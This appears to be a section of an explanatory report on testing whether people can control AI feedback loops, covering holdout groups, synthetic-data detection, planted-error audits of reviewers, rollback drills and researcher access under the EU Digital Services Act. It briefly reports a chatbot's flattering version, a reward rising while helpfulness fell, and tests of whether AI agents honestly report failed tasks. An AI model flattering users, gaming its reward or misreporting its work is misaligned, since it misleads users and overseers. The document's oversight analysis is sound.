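The claim that people can control feedback loops depends on several assumptions, any of which could be false. One is that reviewers would notice a fault. An auditor can use a company's review records to confirm that someone looked at each change, but not that the reviewer would have noticed a fault.

| Assumption | What would refute it | Feasible test | Has anyone run it? |
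|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model | All items do equally well among people the model doesn't influence | Keep a random group of users away from the model | Platforms run many comparisons but publish few |
| Feedback is equally strong for all items | Estimates differ between kinds of item | Compare successive versions, item by item | Published estimates of feedback strength come from artificial settings |
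| Developers can recognise and trace synthetic data | Detectors miss it, or staff can't find its origin | Plant known AI text and trace random samples | Detectors yes, mostly on a small scale |
| A rising reward means users are better off | The reward rises while an independent outcome gets worse | A long experiment with outcomes outside the reward | Partly: Meta's test with hearts counts against it |
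| Companies stop a profitable loop that does harm | A company finds harm and continues because stopping is costly | A full record of harms found and decisions made | Only isolated cases are public |
| Reviewers notice errors | They miss many known errors | Plant errors in their queue | Yes, at airports |
| People can reverse a fault in time | Serious harm occurs first | A timed rollback drill | Published times come mainly from real incidents |

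### Keeping some users away from the model

A platform can show a small random group of users its videos in random order. The model's predictions don't affect which videos these users see first, so if one video holds their attention longer than another, the difference comes from the videos. If all videos did equally well in this group, retraining would have no stable difference between videos to learn. The platform can also check whether the group prefers the videos that the model ranks highly.

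The model may already have changed the tastes of long-standing users, so the best comparison group is new users whom the platform keeps away from the model from the start. These users will probably get worse service, which is one reason to keep the group small.

An ordinary comparison between two algorithms can be misleading if both learn from the same data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes an experiment on a large recommendation system in which one group of users was shown more new content. They consumed more of it, as expected, but so did the control group, whose algorithm had not changed. Because the algorithms shared data, the first group's behaviour influenced what the control group saw. If, for example, consumption of new content rose by 10 percentage points in the first group and 4 in the control group, the comparison would show an effect of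 only 6 points.

To prevent this, the platform can train each algorithm only on its own group's data, using groups of equal size so that neither algorithm has more data to learn from. People can still influence friends in the other group. Assigning everyone in a region to the same algorithm reduces this influence but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

### Checking estimates of feedback strength

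A platform can also use the method Hardt proposes to estimate feedback strength from three successive versions of a model. Doing this separately for each kind of item can show whether promotion helps some kinds more than others and so distorts the ranking.

Once the platform knows the feedback strength b, it can calculate the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model:

stable part = (1 + d) × second prediction − b × first prediction,

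where d is the penalty used in training. In the earlier example with b = 0.5 and no penalty, the predictions 1 and 1.5 give a stable part of 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.

Users who are not exposed to the model provide an independent check on the calculation. If the calculation gives a stable part of 1 for one video and 2 for another, these users should watch the second for about 1 unit longer when they see both equally prominently. If the difference is only 0.3, the calculation is wrong, perhaps because the audience's tastes changed between versions, which the method can wrongly count as feedback. The check is valuable because the platform can collect both sets of data over the same period.

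### Recognising and tracing synthetic data

Developers need to know how often their detectors are wrong, especially on unusual human writing. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that scores whole collections of text, so that errors on individual documents partly cancel out. The detector measures variety of vocabulary, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. The score rises as these measures move further from their usual values in text that predates generative AI.

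The developer then chooses the score above which the detector flags text. Myakala and colleagues aimed to flag no more than 5% of clean text by mistake. When they set the threshold using the same 15 documents that supplied the usual values, the detector wrongly flagged 21% of clean legal, clinical and encyclopedic text. When they used 100 separate documents instead, it wrongly flagged between 4.4% and 6.7% of clean text in every field tested.

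Suppose a developer screens 1,000 batches of text, of which 100 contain a lot of AI writing, and the detector catches 80 of the 100. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the developer also discards 45 clean batches. At 21%, it discards 189, and most of the discarded text is human. Losing specialised human writing could cause some of the same harm as model collapse, which the screening was supposed to prevent.

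The detector also had to distinguish human documents from the output of four small language models. It scored the AI document higher in 82–96% of pairs, even when none of the scoring models came from the same family as the model that wrote the text. But each test used only 12 documents of each kind, the largest writing model had 135 million parameters, and most of the specialised "human" text came from templates. The results are a good reason to set thresholds carefully, but they are weak evidence of how well the detector would recognise text from the leading models of 2026.

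A detector also can't show which model wrote a text, which matters because hidden traits pass most readily between related models. To identify the model, developers need records of each document's source and date and, for synthetic data, the model that produced it. An auditor could test these records by drawing 200 random documents from the training data and asking staff to trace each one. Staff could also add AI-written documents to the incoming data and count how many the system labels correctly. Most web pages can be traced only as far as the website, but a copy archived before late 2022 is very likely to be human writing.

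### Does a higher reward leave people better off?

Meta's experiment with hearts found that one reward could rise while a separate helpfulness score fell. Both were immediate judgements of answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether the chatbot left people better or worse off months later.

A company could test how training on users' reactions affects users by randomly assigning them to two versions of a chatbot that differ only in how much weight their training gave to those reactions. After six months, an independent team would ask both groups about outcomes that played no part in training, such as whether they regretted following the chatbot's advice. The company should choose these outcomes in advance, so that it can't later pick the ones that make its product look good. It should also keep them out of later training rewards.

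The survey must include people who stopped using the chatbot. Suppose each version starts with 1,000 users. With the first version, 200 people have a bad experience and leave, rating their situation 3 out of 10, while the other 800 rate theirs 7. With the second version, everyone stays and the average rating is 6.5. Surveying only the remaining users would make the first version look better, by 7 to 6.5, when its average among everyone who started is only 6.2.

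### Will companies stop a profitable loop?

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, which shows that a company can act quickly. But users had noticed the fault, the company had an earlier version ready, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the flattery would have been profitable. A better test would be how a company responds to a fault that raises revenue, harms people in ways they don't notice and is expensive to remove.

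Public rollbacks are a biased sample of how companies respond when they discover harm, because a company that does nothing has no reason to announce it. Ten announced rollbacks would look reassuring if companies had known of twelve harms, but not if they had known of a hundred. To judge this, outsiders would need a register of every harm staff found, the expected cost of fixing it, and what managers decided. Court cases sometimes reveal part of this information, as with Google's internal study of how worse search results would affect its revenue.

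A company could also set a limit in advance. For example, it could promise to withdraw a version if the share of survey respondents who report regret rises by 2 percentage points, and give an outside auditor the results. If regret passes the limit and the company keeps the version, the assumption fails for that company. Staff might still avoid looking for harm that would oblige them to act, so the auditor should choose what to measure.

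### Planting errors in a reviewer's queue

An employer can estimate what share of errors its reviewers miss by planting known ones among ordinary cases. Suppose a team misses 12 of 40 planted errors, or 30%. A simple way to calculate the uncertainty is to add two misses and two catches, which gives an adjusted miss rate of 14/44, or 31.8%. The standard error is √(0.318 × 0.682/44), or about 7 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 46%.

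That range, 18–46%, is too wide for some purposes. The earlier example was a runaway loop with a feedback strength of 1.2 and no penalty. If reviewers removed the model's influence from the data except where they missed it, predictions would settle at about 1.3 times the stable signal with a miss rate of 18%, and at about 2.2 times with a miss rate of 46%. If the team missed 120 of 400 planted errors, the range would narrow to 26–35%. These calculations assume that misses are independent, and the uncertainty is greater if one tired reviewer made most of them.

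Airports have long used this method. Their X-ray machines insert images of guns, knives or bombs into the scans of real bags, then show the screener whether a suspected item was fake. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The target rate was one image in 2.9% of bags.

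Reliability is the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took about 100 images per screener. The researchers recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score affects someone's job, which took 214 images on average. Forty planted errors can therefore give a rough estimate of a team's performance but are a poor basis for judging one person. If 2.9% of a reviewer's 200 daily cases contained planted errors, the reviewer would take about 17 working days to see 100 of them.

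The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners caught 79% of these items, and those who did better on the planted images also did better on these tests. But they caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. In an earlier study, screeners thought about a third of such images looked unrealistic. Employers should therefore expect tests with planted errors to overestimate how many real errors their staff catch, and should use real past mistakes where they can.

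Planted errors also become less useful if they are too easy to spot. As screeners at this airport improved, or learned to recognise the images, their scores bunched near the top, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189.

Planting errors changes people's behaviour as well as measuring it. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, so planted errors can keep them alert. But an airport screener who learns that a bag contains no fake item may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. The airport data also couldn't provide a proper measure of false alarms. A benefits office should count false alarms too, since an official who rejects every application would catch every planted error.

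Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who supervise AI agents should get a break, a different task or retraining when they miss planted errors. They also suggest giving the agents impossible tasks, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file, to see whether they report the failure. In both cases, software must remove the planted material before it can affect a real person or enter the training data. A developer could also exclude approvals by reviewers who miss too many errors from the training data, which would weaken the loop in which tired reviewers train a model to produce work that is easy to approve.

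### Rollback drills

In a rollback drill, an organisation puts a harmless fault into a small part of its live system without warning the staff on duty, and times how long they take to remove it. For example, a video app could slightly raise the scores of videos whose titles begin with Q.

Suppose staff take 40 hours to notice a change in an AI system's behaviour, 12 to find the cause, 8 to get permission to act and 4 to restore the earlier version. The full response takes 64 hours, but a company that practises only the restoration would record 4 hours. Restoration was also a small part of the total when OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o, taking about one day out of five.

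The drill should continue until staff have removed the affected records from the training data and checked that the restored version doesn't contain the fault. A public body also needs to practise finding the people affected by a wrong decision and correcting their cases. The Dutch benefits scandal shows that this can take far longer than switching off a model.

The result is useful only when compared with how quickly a real fault could do serious harm. It is also probably optimistic, because whoever planted the fault knows it can be removed, and staff may behave differently if they suspect a drill.

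### What outsiders can test

Researchers can run some experiments without a company's help. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains how to do this with a browser extension that intercepts a participant's feed, rescores the posts and reorders them. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used this method on X, with survey questions placed among the posts. Changing the ranking of posts hostile to political opponents changed how participants felt about those opponents.

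Outsiders can also estimate a platform's influence from existing data. *Performative Power* (2022) defines this influence as the largest average change in people's behaviour that a firm could cause with a given set of actions. It uses an earlier study of search advertising, in which an advertisement got 0.0048 more clicks per display (21%) in first place than in second. The search company's influence is at least this large, since it can do more than swap two advertisements.

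These methods show that a platform can change what people do or feel, but not whether that change alters the platform's next model. To test that, researchers would need records of successive versions of the model, including what each one showed people and which data it was trained on. Only the company could train versions with and without recent user data and compare them.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can ask the largest online platforms directly for public data, or ask a national regulator to approve access to non-public data. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a page from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions for access to non-public data, including that applicants be independent of commercial interests, keep the data secure and study a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to elections.

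The second route opened in October 2025 and has been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports, from a conference talk by Katrin Weller, that they had approved none by mid-September. Researchers have asked for the results of platforms' internal experiments, which would be especially useful for studying feedback loops. But they have to guess what data exists, because the catalogues platforms must provide are still superficial.

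In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their application for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election was rejected. They applied on the first day applications were open, and almost four months later the Irish regulator found that they had failed five of the seven conditions. They couldn't prove that they were eligible researchers because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They accept much of the blame and advise others to prepare an application as they would a legal case, with help from their university's lawyers and security staff. Strict checks are reasonable for sensitive data, but well-funded universities can meet them more easily.

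Access to public data varies by platform. In March 2026, Bruns cited a tracker based on researchers' own reports, in which X had rejected about three-quarters of applications and TikTok had approved about three-quarters. The Commission has fined X for breaking the rules, and in July it accepted the company's plan to improve transparency and researchers' access. X has six months to carry out the plan, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

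The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) in August 2026, and OpenAI must comply with the additional duties by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Researchers could then request existing data about how people's reactions affect the model, if they can link the request to a systemic risk. However, they couldn't use this right to make a company run a new experiment.

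Audits offer another kind of access. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and independent audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes these reports as lengthy and often hard to understand. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has built a searchable library of them. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first US state law requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

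An auditor can examine material that a company would never publish, but the public has to rely on the auditor's summary. A good summary would include miss rates for planted errors and times from rollback drills. These figures reveal little about how a model works, so companies would have less reason to keep them secret.
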